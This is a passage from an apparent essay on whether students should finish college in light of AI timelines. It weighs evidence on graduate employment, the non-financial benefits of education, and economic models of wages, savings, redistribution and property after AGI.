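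Timing is another problem, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to lose ground before ChatGPT appeared, as Frank and colleagues also found. The Stanford economists attribute 13 points of the roughly 30-point relative decline since the 2020 peak to the end of that boom. The other 17 points took exposed jobs below their position before the pandemic. Other critics blame higher interest rates or remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Accounting for interest rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged, and accounting for remote work reduces it to 15 points. However, Lambert and Schindler found a much larger role for remote work in data from online profiles and job advertisements.

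The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 in a large census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary for general readers, the economists add that some of their estimates adjust for firms' overall hiring, and that improvements to the data made these more sensitive to technical choices. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

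Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started to look, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

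Both findings could be correct. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2%. Young people seem to be losing access to particular careers. There are signs of this in Sweden too. According to Dagens PS, a study by a government agency and Uppsala University found that graduates of AI-exposed degrees were having more trouble getting established and that their earnings had grown less than other graduates'.

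None of this shows how many beginners firms will hire in 2029. Todd notes that if AI can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year, it will do 4% of the job after one year, 32% after two and all of it after three. Employment figures would barely change for the first two years.

A student could use the Stanford findings to justify leaving college, but the findings are about age, so they don't show that someone who starts work at 20 will be safe at 23. The argument for leaving is that the gap is widening, people who already have jobs are keeping them, and experience appears to protect workers, so getting a job before it becomes even harder would be worth more than a better degree. But the gap is much smaller for workers aged 26 to 30, an age the student won't reach until 2033, and by then AI may be able to do what experienced workers do now.

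Another student could use the same findings to justify staying. If firms are hiring fewer beginners, someone who leaves without a degree competes at a disadvantage with a growing number of applicants. The paper also found smaller differences between exposed and less exposed jobs in occupations where most workers are graduates, although employment of young people in those occupations was falling overall. In occupations with few graduates, employment in exposed jobs was falling behind that in less exposed jobs for workers up to the age of 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less. But a student who stays might graduate in 2029 into a market with even fewer openings.

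The evidence is more useful for choosing a first job than for choosing when to start one. A student has a reason to start sooner if she has been offered a job that would teach her skills AI lacks, but not if the job is the routine office work that firms are automating.

### Moves between leaving and staying

Most students have options between dropping out and ignoring AI. The table uses the earlier example of a student with two years of college left and compares her total pay since the start of 2027 under five plans, again leaving out fees and interest.

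| Plan | Pay by end of 2030 | Pay by end of 2031 | Pay by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for good | $160,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Finish full-time | $140,000 | $210,000 | $560,000 |
| Finish, with a $10,000 internship each summer | $160,000 | $230,000 | $580,000 |
| Work for a year, then finish | $110,000 | $180,000 | $530,000 |
| Study half-time for four years and work half-time | $80,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |

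Internships do best because they don't delay the degree. By the end of 2030 they have made up the whole difference between finishing and leaving. They also let employers see her work before she applies for a permanent job. But firms that are cutting entry-level jobs may offer fewer internships.

Part-time study does badly at every date in the table. The degree raises her pay only once she finishes it, so spreading it over four years delays the raise while she earns half a salary. Part-time study makes sense if the job itself is valuable, if she could not otherwise afford to study, or if her employer pays the fees.

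A leave of absence costs her $30,000 if she returns after a year, because she swaps a year at a graduate's salary for a year at $40,000. It lets her decide in 2028, when she will know more about AI and her own prospects. Charles Muehlberger of Princeton took a similar gap year to build a company that makes AI models run offline on people's own devices. In the sprint calculation, suppose a year's leave achieves 3 units if timelines are short and 48 if they are not, compared with 50 for the slow start. Leave then beats both staying and leaving for good whenever the chance of short timelines is between 40% and 96%. It works this well only if the university guarantees her place and she would actually go back.

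Summer programmes offer a shorter trial. TekTrek, the San Francisco programme that Jacob joined, recruits mainly from MIT, Harvard and Princeton and aims to send students back to campus in the autumn. Some students who spent the summer on start-ups said they had learned more in a month than in a semester of college, according to Entrepreneur's *Elite Students Are Turning Away From Cushy Jobs*. They said this a few weeks into an exciting project, and most did not yet know whether anyone would buy what they were making.

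Side projects require giving up even less. Todd recommends them to anyone who wants to work on risks from AI, as part of a plan that takes about three months. A person takes a short course in the field, picks a broad kind of work such as research, policy, communications or operations, and asks people at organisations she would like to join what would make her the best candidate in three months. She then applies widely, including for fellowships that last from three months to two years, and uses any spare time to produce something she can show employers. Todd warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, and a student who tries this during a long vacation still has her place at university.

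Students can also adapt without leaving university by changing subject. The Los Angeles Times' *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (2026) describes Josephine Timperman, a student in Ohio who switched from business analytics to marketing because AI could easily automate the statistics and coding she was learning. She kept analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's degree in it, which hedges her choice without giving up much. But nobody can tell her whether marketing is safer, and university advisers have little concrete guidance to offer.

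Todd doubts that a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead. Office jobs still pay much more, and plumbing may not overtake them for a long time. He suggests she look for office work that depends on social skills, management or messy problems, and change direction again as AI improves. He thinks complex physical work is a stronger option than it used to be for someone already undecided between college and a trade.

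## Reasons to study that do not depend on earnings

The calculations so far treat a course as worthwhile only if it raises later pay. If AI ended paid work, people might still have good reasons to study. In New University, the campus newspaper of the University of California, Irvine, student Brian Lee asks classmates why they are at university if not to follow their curiosity, challenge themselves or build a stronger sense of self and community.

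Education can be worth having even if it doesn't raise a student's pay. She may enjoy the course itself. It may improve her health and judgement, make her relationships happier and give her more interest in public life. It may also bring her friends and social status. And she may want to understand something, such as cell biology or the fall of Rome, whether or not the knowledge is useful.

### Enjoying the course

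Students seem to pay for enjoyment. American colleges attract more and better applicants after their basketball or football team has a good year, and a winning team is unlikely to raise a graduate's salary. Some students also choose subjects or graduate degrees that lower their expected income, though they may be hoping for a more pleasant job later.

When transformative AI arrives matters less for the enjoyment of studying than for the pay, because students enjoy college while they are there and earn the extra pay later. A job market collapse in 2029 would not take away the two happy years a student had just spent at college.

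### Health, judgement and civic life

More educated people tend to live longer. *Effects of education on adult mortality* (Balaj, Henson and colleagues, 2024) combined 603 studies from 59 countries and found that each extra year of education was associated with a 1.9% lower risk of death. Most of these studies only compared people with more and less schooling, who also differ in family background, childhood health and ability. Naik guesses in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Ability Bias for X* that ability explains most links of this kind and that schooling itself causes very little.

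Changes in the law offer a better test. When a government raises the school-leaving age, pupils born just after the cut-off date have to stay in school longer than pupils born just before it. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the extra schooling.

The most encouraging results come from American states that changed their school-leaving ages at different times. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of one extra year of compulsory schooling. The figures for life satisfaction come from similar reforms in Britain.

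| Outcome | Average | Effect of an extra year | Effect after accounting for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in the last national election | 49% | +9.0 | +8.9 |
| Satisfied with life | 86% | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| Divorced | 14% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Oldest child behind at school | 20% | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Taken at face value, almost three-quarters of the gain in life satisfaction has nothing to do with income. But several later studies found smaller benefits or none. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* (Hollenbach, Schmitz and Tawiah, 2026) found that West German reforms extending compulsory schooling from eight years to nine had no significant effect on hospital stays, diagnosed illnesses or weight between the ages of 30 and 74. It lists 24 earlier studies, more than half of which found no significant effect on health. *Education and Later-Life Mortality* (Masuda and Shigeoka) found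 no improvement in mortality up to the age of 87 from a 1947 Japanese reform that added up to three years of schooling.

Two papers that use UK Biobank, a large health database, reach different conclusions about the effects of education. In *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income*, Davies, Dickson and colleagues (2023) studied Britain's 1972 increase in the school-leaving age from 15 to 16, and also compared people with different genetic tendencies to stay in education. Both methods suggested that extra education reduces deaths, heart attacks and diabetes, though it increases drinking. *Disentangling potential causal effects of educational duration on well-being* added comparisons between siblings and attributed most of the links with education to other causes. The two papers adjust for year of birth in different ways. The second paper's adjustment also made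 the reform's effect on income disappear, so it may remove real effects along with false ones.

The evidence on civic life and judgement is also mixed. According to research that Hollenbach and colleagues cite, the German reform made people more favourable to immigration but did not affect their political participation, while the American laws apparently increased voting a great deal. Entorf and Dohmen (2025), in *The effect of compulsory education on non-cognitive skills*, found that longer schooling under reforms in four low- and middle-income countries made people more open to experience and more inclined to consider alternative solutions, but less patient and less persistent. In simple comparisons, however, people with more education appear more patient. In American surveys, more than half of high school dropouts agreed that a person has to live for today, compared with under 30% of college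 graduates.

These reforms mostly affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school, so they are weak evidence about a 20-year-old who is keen to study. Hollenbach and colleagues cite separate work on university education, in which the people who least wanted to attend did not seem to gain income or mental ability from attending. An eager student may well gain more than either group.

### Benefits that come from having a job

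Some benefits of education that seem separate from pay depend on having a job. Bertermann, Kamhöfer and Schildberg-Hörisch (2023), in *More Education Does Make You Happier*, used the German reforms and the opening of new, more academic schools to study 27,714 people. On average, extra schooling had no effect on life satisfaction. Among people with jobs, however, each extra year raised it by 6.4% of a standard deviation, about as much as a 20% rise in household income. Among people without jobs, each extra year lowered it by 14.5% of a standard deviation, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern also held for people who had lost their jobs because a plant closed. Much of the harm seems to come from disappointment, because education raises the income people hope for and people without jobs don't earn it.

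This split might explain why other findings conflict. *Transforming lives* (Dursun and Cesur, 2016) studied Turkey's extension of compulsory schooling from five years to eight and found that women who earned at least a middle school diploma were more likely to be happy. But *Does compulsory education really increase life satisfaction?* (2017) found no evidence that Britain's 1972 reform raised life satisfaction, which casts doubt on the British figure in the table.

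The German finding may not mean that a degree would make a student unhappier if AI ended paid work, because the jobless Germans lived among people who had jobs. If nobody had a job, a graduate would have less reason to feel that she had failed, and she might adjust her hopes. The finding is more worrying for a long transition in which AI takes graduates' jobs while other people keep theirs.

Education's effect on lifespan may also depend on the labour market. Galama, Lleras-Muney and van Kippersluis (2018) concluded in *The Effect of Education on Health and Mortality* that education lowers mortality in some places but not in others, and that the difference seems to depend partly on how well education pays. In UK Biobank, people who stayed in education longer than their siblings were more satisfied with their finances and less neurotic, but both differences shrank and became statistically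 insignificant after adjustment for income.

The last column of the table adjusts for income, but not for the other benefits of a good job. Educated people tend to have work that offers more independence and a greater sense of achievement, which a government could not replace by sending everyone a cheque. Of the benefits in the table, voting seems the most likely to remain if paid work disappears, although the German evidence is a reason for doubt.

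### Friends and standing

University students have thousands of people of similar age around them and time to get to know one another. Education also affects whom people marry. Among 1.4 million Norwegian siblings, those with an extra year of schooling had spouses with almost a quarter of a year more schooling on average, and accounting for income barely changed this. Better-educated siblings were also slightly less likely to be divorced.

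*Disentangling potential causal effects* found no effect of education on satisfaction with family life under any of its four methods, and one method suggested that education lowers satisfaction with friendships. A student's classmates may matter more than the length of their schooling. Galama and colleagues found that school reforms reduced smoking only when they changed pupils' academic track or classmates, not when they just added time.

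Standing is different because it depends on having more education than other people. Some researchers find that a person's own education raises her life satisfaction by about as much as the education of the people she compares herself with lowers it. A student can gain standing by studying for another year, but not if everyone else does the same.

A degree's prestige could also fade for reasons unrelated to pay. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson points out that engines made physical strength a weaker source of status, and she expects AI to disrupt the advantages that intelligence now brings. A student who goes to university mainly to impress people therefore takes the risk that people will soon admire something else, which would not affect the friendships she makes there.

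### Study in a life without work

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that people work for the sake of leisure, as they go to war for the sake of peace, so a city must teach its citizens to use leisure well. He distinguished leisure from amusement, which only refreshes people for more work. He thought the young should learn music even though, unlike reading, it has little practical use. His citizens had leisure because slaves and labourers did the work, and machines might one day give everyone the same leisure.

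John Dewey disliked the split between liberal education and practical training that Aristotle took for granted. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he traced it to societies in which some people laboured so that others could be free. He wanted every student to learn through activities that serve a purpose, and he thought the aim of education was the capacity to keep growing. If machines did all the useful work, Aristotle's curriculum would be easier to keep than Dewey's. But Dewey also wanted schools to prepare people to govern themselves together, and people would still need that preparation if they had to decide what AI should be allowed to do.

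The philosopher John Danaher asks in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) whether people could flourish without work. Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article* describes several of the threats to flourishing that Danaher identifies. If machines do everything important, people have fewer chances to do something valuable for others, and their sense of achievement weakens because their efforts no longer affect the world. AI may also make the world harder to understand.

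Study helps most with the last of these. A student who works through a proof that AI found first adds nothing to mathematics, but she comes to understand the proof, which nobody can do for her. Danaher's preferred future resembles a world of games, in which people develop skill for its own sake within rules they have chosen. Much of what students do already fits that description, since they work on problems whose answers their teachers know.

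In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines technology that could put knowledge directly into a person's brain, which would make the effort of learning unnecessary. People could still set themselves goals that require their own effort, such as learning Greek by ordinary study. His argument challenges the idea that study will always have a point, but it concerns a future well beyond anything a student needs to plan for in 2027.

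Evidence from existing societies suggests that people can find purpose outside work, though not mainly through courses. Stevenson shows that life satisfaction is higher in richer countries, while a sense of purpose is higher in poorer ones, largely because people there are more religious. Lower-paid workers report more purpose after they retire. In a Japanese government survey, people who felt strongly that their lives were worth living volunteered and did community work more than others.

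Stevenson also describes American housewives in the 1950s and 1960s, when appliances had removed much of the need for their labour. Betty Friedan urged them to look for purpose in education, civic life, creative pursuits and paid work. Education was only part of her answer, and for many women it led to a job. In a world without jobs, graduates would need another use for what they had learned.

### Learning alone, or later

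A curious person can study without enrolling, by reading, watching free lectures and asking an AI tutor questions at any hour, for very little money. If she only wants to understand a subject, this may be as good as a degree, or better if the university teaches the subject badly. But most people who sign up for free online courses don't finish them, although many never meant to. An AI tutor can set deadlines, but she can ignore them without consequence. Laboratories and friends are also hard to replace outside a university. She could find out whether she needs a university by working through one term's syllabus on her own.

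She could also wait until she has more time. If paid work disappears, she will no longer have to give up a salary to study. The table uses the examples from earlier sections and leaves out interest and any effect on later pay.

| Course | Fees and lost pay now | Cost after paid work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of medical school | $440,000 | $200,000 |
| The last two years of college | $110,000 | $30,000 |
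| A five-year funded PhD instead of a research job | $100,000 | Nothing, if universities still waive fees |

The case for waiting to study is strong if she is confident of a future in which everyone lives well without working. In the other three possible futures, she may never get the chance if she waits. If change is slow, she will probably be busy with a job and perhaps a family. If wages collapse and government support is inadequate, she may be unable to afford even the fees. After a catastrophe, there may be no universities.

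Some of what college offers is also hard to postpone. A 45-year-old can study history as well as a 20-year-old, but she can't leave home for the first time with a thousand people doing the same. Someone who learns to enjoy poetry at 20 has 25 more years to enjoy it than someone who learns at 45. If AI ended millions of jobs at once, older students might have more company than they do now, because many people their age would have time to study. They would still have to organise that time without an employer or a timetable. Marinescu worries that people may drift if nothing encourages them to pursue what they value, as wages encourage them to work.

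A more practical objection is that a degree is an expensive way to buy enjoyment. Each of the last two years of college costs the student in the table $55,000. She could take the job instead and spend a few thousand dollars a year on evening classes and trips with friends.

A student rarely has to justify the whole cost of college by enjoyment, because the degree might still raise her pay. Suppose it would raise her salary from $40,000 to $70,000, and the median date at which AI ends that advantage is 2030. At 3% interest, the break-even formula gives an average loss of about $17,500 from finishing college, so the friends, enjoyment and learning need to be worth only that much to her. For medical school, with a salary premium of $140,000 a year and the same median date, the average loss is about $180,000. Few people would pay that for the experience of medical training unless they also care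 a great deal about treating patients.

### Would she go if it never raised her pay?

A student can ask herself whether she would choose this course, at this price, if it never raised her pay. If she would, and she can pay without debts that would trap her if wages fell, she doesn't need a forecast of AI to justify enrolling. If she wouldn't, her reasons for enrolling depend at least partly on future pay, so it matters when she expects transformative AI to arrive.

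A prospective student can easily answer yes out of a wish for standing rather than interest in the subject. Imagining that she could never tell anyone about the degree helps her separate the two motives. Her current habits are better evidence than this exercise. Someone who reads about the subject in her free time can be fairly confident that she would enjoy studying it, while someone who has never done that could take a single course first.

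Whether a subject is worth studying for its own sake depends partly on the price, which a student can often lower. Someone who wouldn't pay $55,000 a year to study philosophy might happily do it at a cheap public university near home, with a scholarship, or in the evenings after work.

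## Whether savings will still matter after AGI

A student who turns down long training can start earning and saving years earlier, and her savings could replace part of her pay if AI took her job. For that to work, the income that workers lose has to go to people who own capital, and she has to be able to keep what she owns. She also has to want things that only money will buy.

### Why income could move from workers to owners

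In developed countries, workers have historically received between 60% and 80% of all income, and the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms have received the rest. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why the workers' share has stayed in that range. A hammer is of little use without a worker to hold it, so as owners accumulate hammers, each extra hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would break this pattern.

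Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the change with a production function. An economy has K units of capital, L units of labour and a level of technology A. Machines can do a share Φ of all tasks and only people can do the rest. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing too little of another. With one of the values the paper uses for that difficulty, output is

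Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

as long as labour is scarce. Once Φ reaches K/(K + L), labour stops being scarce and output becomes

Y = A × (K + L)

An extra worker then adds as much output as an extra unit of capital, so each earns A. The table shows what happens as machines become able to do more tasks, with A and L set to 1 and K set to 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Income per unit of capital | Labour share |
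|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people compete for the tasks that are left. Between the second row and the last, output grows by half while the wage falls by 79%.

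The income of a worker with no capital falls from 4.7 to 1.0. A worker who owns five units, half the average, has an income of 5.9 in the second row and 6.0 in the last. This difference is the basic reason to invest less in human capital and more in financial capital if machines are about to replace labour.

### When wages fall and when they rise

The table holds capital fixed. In reality people would build more machines, which makes labour scarcer and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh simulate automation and capital growth together in four scenarios. If automation continues at its traditional pace, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines take over the last tasks. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly learns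 many tasks but still can't do a long tail of others. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has been built to make labour scarce again. A worker in that scenario would need savings to cover several years of low wages rather than the rest of her life.

With the paper's parameters, wages keep growing in the long run if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18% a year, when that share shrinks by 9% a year. Automation faster than this helps owners more than workers.

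Wages could also rise after machines can do everything. They would then equal A, the level of technology, which might grow quickly if AI did research. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. But scarce raw materials would make the outlook worse. If 10% of income goes to raw materials, wages peak after about ten years even at the traditional pace of automation.

Pay might even fall below what it costs to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, adds land, W, to a standard production function:

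Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

The wage is a × Y/L, and AI that can do any job acts like an enormous increase in L. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.35 and c is 0.05. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by 21%, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would have to improve more than sixfold to offset the larger fall, but only by 26% to offset the smaller one.

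A 26% improvement is modest for AI that can do research, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI. Eventually, though, technology would approach its physical limits while land and energy stayed scarce. People would still be relatively better at some tasks than at others, but the pay for those tasks might not buy enough food. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even then, people would not necessarily starve, because they could live on dividends, benefits or charity.

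A falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. If capital grows a hundredfold and A doubles, the labour share in Korinek and Suh's second formula falls almost to zero, yet the wage doubles. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, similarly concludes in an episode on a paper by Pascual Restrepo that real wages could rise even as labour's share collapses, if people still pay one another for work they want a human to do.

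Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) concludes that demand for human performers, cooks or carers will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. In principle, such demand could also keep the share high, since someone with a warehouse full of every machine-made good might prefer one concert ticket to a second warehouse. But people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers, yet singers still earn a negligible share of income today. Human services also take time to enjoy, and better machine-made entertainment would compete for that time.

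The student's wage matters more to her than labour's share of the economy. If wages double while capital owners' incomes grow a hundredfold, she can live well without savings, though she may never afford a house on a beautiful beach. But if wages collapse, she needs another income.

### The argument that capital will matter more than ever

Some people think capital will matter more after AGI than ever before. Today, it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results. A rich person who wants to build a great laboratory must recognise talented people, find them before rivals do, and attract them even though they may care more about their own ideas than about pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. With AI workers, anyone with enough money could run copies of the best one, and talented people without money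 would lose their usual way to get ahead.

This argument is mainly about power rather than personal finance. Governments now have strong reasons to educate people and keep them prosperous, because people pay taxes, serve in armies and can go on strike. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, a government could neglect its people without becoming poorer or weaker. A country might also become static, with the same families at the top forever. At least one prominent proponent has objected to readers treating the argument as advice to get rich, and would rather they did something ambitious while human effort still makes a difference.

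### Why saving could still be a poor plan

Saving could be a mistake even if money still exists after AGI, for three reasons given in the leading reply to the argument for capital. First, people could lose their savings because of a war, a loss of control over AI, or new rulers who hand out wealth according to loyalty. Second, savings that did carry over might buy little that people need. Moving from a cheap flat to a pleasant house makes a large difference to someone's life now, but going from owning half a planet to owning a whole one would make almost none. Third, money can influence how AI turns out today, when few people are spending it for that purpose, but after AGI it would compete with nearly all the wealth in the world.

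One answer to the point about catastrophe is that people should plan for futures that last and that they can affect. This works when a saver compares savings with a degree, since both would benefit her later, but not when she compares them with a trip this summer, which she would enjoy before anything went wrong. In that comparison, a 20% chance of catastrophe or seizure should reduce the value she puts on savings by about 20%.

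The claim that needs will be cheap to meet is also doubtful. If money could buy extra centuries of life, or a faster and happier mind, people might want far more of it than they do now. But a government might provide such things to everyone, and a student can't confidently plan for them. The more practical worry is that AI could make ordinary goods cheap for its owners but leave other people without an income.

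For someone who wants to do good, a rough calculation favours giving now over saving. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is 2 parts in a billion. Suppose an altruist keeps that share through the transition and has ten times as much influence per dollar as other owners, because few of them care about the long-term future. She would then influence 20 parts in a billion of what happens. If an extra $10 billion spent on AI safety now would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, $1 million would cut it by 1,000 parts in a billion, which is 50 times as much. This result depends heavily on the guess about safety spending. If $10 billion would cut the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, saving would do equally well.

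For a person who wants security, the disagreement is mainly about how likely it is that wages collapse, transfers are inadequate and property survives. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, and her savings yield $10,000 a year. If everyone already receives the equivalent of $500,000, the extra income raises her satisfaction by 0.02 units. If she would otherwise live on $5,000, the same income raises her satisfaction by 1.1 units, or 55 times as much. Even if shared abundance were 50 times as likely as the bad outcome, more than half of the expected benefit of saving would come from the bad outcome. Someone who expects only abundance or catastrophe has little reason to save for life after AGI, but she would have to be very confident to rule out every outcome in between.

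The same reasoning weakens the case for accumulating a fortune, because the first few thousand dollars of income provide most of the benefit. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, told Patel in a June 2026 interview that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people", even without redistribution. If capital is productive enough to replace most workers, it should also earn very high returns. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a return of 40% a year after depreciation once machines can do everything, so $50,000 would yield $20,000 a year. That figure comes from a stylised model, and a small investor may not get such a return. The income would also buy less if AI firms bid up the price of land and food.

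### Why some owners would pull ahead

Savings can protect a person from poverty and still leave her far behind people who own more. The top 1% of American households by wealth own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

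The wealth gap between patient and impatient savers would then widen. Suppose two people have equal wealth and both earn 20% a year on it, but one reinvests 90% of the income and the other 50%. Their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and after 30 years the first is about eight times as rich. Today, such gaps partly correct themselves because accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, but this would not happen with full automation.

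Differences in returns have a similar effect. If both people reinvest 90% but one earns 20% and the other 15%, the first is about three times as rich after 30 years. Rich investors can already buy into private companies that most people can't, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

A small saver can't keep up with someone a thousand times richer by being frugal, because the richer person can reinvest a larger share of their wealth. That may not matter if she wants food, medicine and a home, but her wealth relative to other people's does matter if she wants political influence or a rare piece of land. Spending all her savings would also be a more serious mistake than it is now, because she could no longer earn the money back by working.

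### What redistribution would mean for a small saver

Governments could make private savings much less important. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. The table leaves out private philanthropy, which gives citizens no control, and adds free public services, which the essay discusses separately.

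| Scheme | What people receive | What it means for a small saver |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | She needs less of her own money, unless a later government cuts the payments |
| Universal basic services | Free essentials, such as housing and food | Her savings buy whatever the government leaves out |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | The income continues if firms move abroad, but politicians control the fund |
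| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | She gets savings without having to save, though she may not be free to sell them |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, plus a device that can shut down some of the machines | Her claim no longer rests on the law alone, but the switches themselves could be very dangerous |

Many people worry that a basic income would leave people dependent on whoever was in power. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel that this worries him a lot, because labour now gives people an income that no election can take away. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be overstated, since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose work it doesn't need. That is encouraging, but those people live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and can vote and strike on their behalf.

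Basic capital has a different weakness. The government has to choose which shares people get, and Imas points out that it could choose badly. It might hand out shares in today's leading AI company just before a robotics firm overtakes it. People with their own savings could hold other investments.

How a government raises and distributes the money also affects savers. Trammell favours a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would take most from the largest fortunes and could leave a small saver better off. Even a flat tax on spending would help her if the government shared the revenue equally. With a 30% tax, someone who spends $20,000 a year in a country where the average is $100,000 would pay $6,000 and receive $30,000. Means-tested benefits could hurt her, since even modest savings could disqualify her from help that a neighbour without savings receives. She can't know which approach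 a future government will choose.

### Why the country matters

A basic income depends on a government that can tax the owners of AI. The United States could tax firms on its own territory, but many countries have no large AI companies or chip factories. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell argues that this will stop working once machines can run without workers, and that each country's income will then depend mainly on the capital it already has. Natural resources would not make up the difference, because they earn only about 5% of world income.

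Even a country with plenty of AI might struggle to tax it, because owners can build their next factory somewhere else. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other after around a decade, but if it earns 100%, this takes only a year. International agreement on taxes would help, but a country that attracted enough capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

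Someone in Nigeria therefore has a stronger reason to own shares in foreign companies than someone in the United States with the same forecast, because the Nigerian government may have much less to give her. She probably also finds it harder to save. Trammell suggested to Patel that such countries could invest through a national fund or help their citizens buy shares. Either would give people a claim on firms that their government can't tax. But the country where those firms are based would decide whether to honour the claims, and foreign shareholders can't vote there.

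Citizenship could matter as much as location. Voters may not want to share payments with newcomers, and governments would have less reason to admit immigrants if they no longer needed workers. A foreign student in Boston might lose her job to AI and receive nothing, even though she lives in the country that gains most from AI. For her, the right to stay could be worth more than several years of savings. A US citizen can count on transfers a little more, though fewer than half of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey supported a universal basic income.

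### Threats to ownership itself

Savings also have a hazard rate, meaning a yearly risk of being lost. At 2% a year, they have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, and at 5% a year, a 22% chance. High returns could raise the average outcome despite this risk, but a higher average wouldn't help people who lose all their savings and can't earn wages.

The most obvious threat is expropriation. A government might seize shares in AI companies during a war, or because voters were angry about inequality. A small saver might gain if the government shared the proceeds, but she would be badly off if it gave them to its supporters. A government that no longer depends on its people may also be less inclined to protect their property. Her savings may therefore be least secure if she has no wages and the government doesn't care about her welfare, which is when she would need them most.

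Large owners want their property to be secure, and small savers now benefit because the law makes companies treat holders of the same shares alike. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an essay on how investors might lose their holdings, doubts that this protection will last. In one of its examples, a company's main shareholders also own a second firm, which buys out everyone else at a surprisingly low price. Another company might hire its important investors and pay them large salaries instead of paying dividends to all, or issue cheap new shares to insiders, diluting everyone else's stake. Existing laws forbid much of this, but firms with the best AI might find ways around them faster than courts could respond.

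Fraud could also become harder to detect. The essay describes a hypothetical in which malware replaces everything a person sees online. Her brokerage account shows that her shares in the chipmaker Nvidia have become worthless, and fake news reports and videos explain why. When she phones the police, she isn't sure whether a real officer has answered. Such a complete deception seems far-fetched, since she could visit a bank or ask a friend. A more limited version, such as a convincing call from someone who claims to be her broker, would be much easier to carry out. Legal rights are of little use to a saver who can't find out what she owns or prove that someone took it.

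AI systems might eventually own most capital themselves. A reader of Trammell's essay argues that rapid change will keep creating new kinds of capital, that AI will understand them better than people do, and that the human share of wealth will fall towards zero. That could happen through ordinary trading without theft. People who held shares in a broad range of companies would be harder to exploit, but they might miss the new assets.

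The essay on keeping capital nonetheless advises people to invest, because owners may do very well in the next few years, but not to rely on shares in the very long term. This advice suits a saver who mainly needs her savings to last from her final wage until an adequate system of transfers is in place. If that gap is five years and she has a 2% chance of losing her savings each year, she has about a 90% chance of still having them at the end.

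## How much to save

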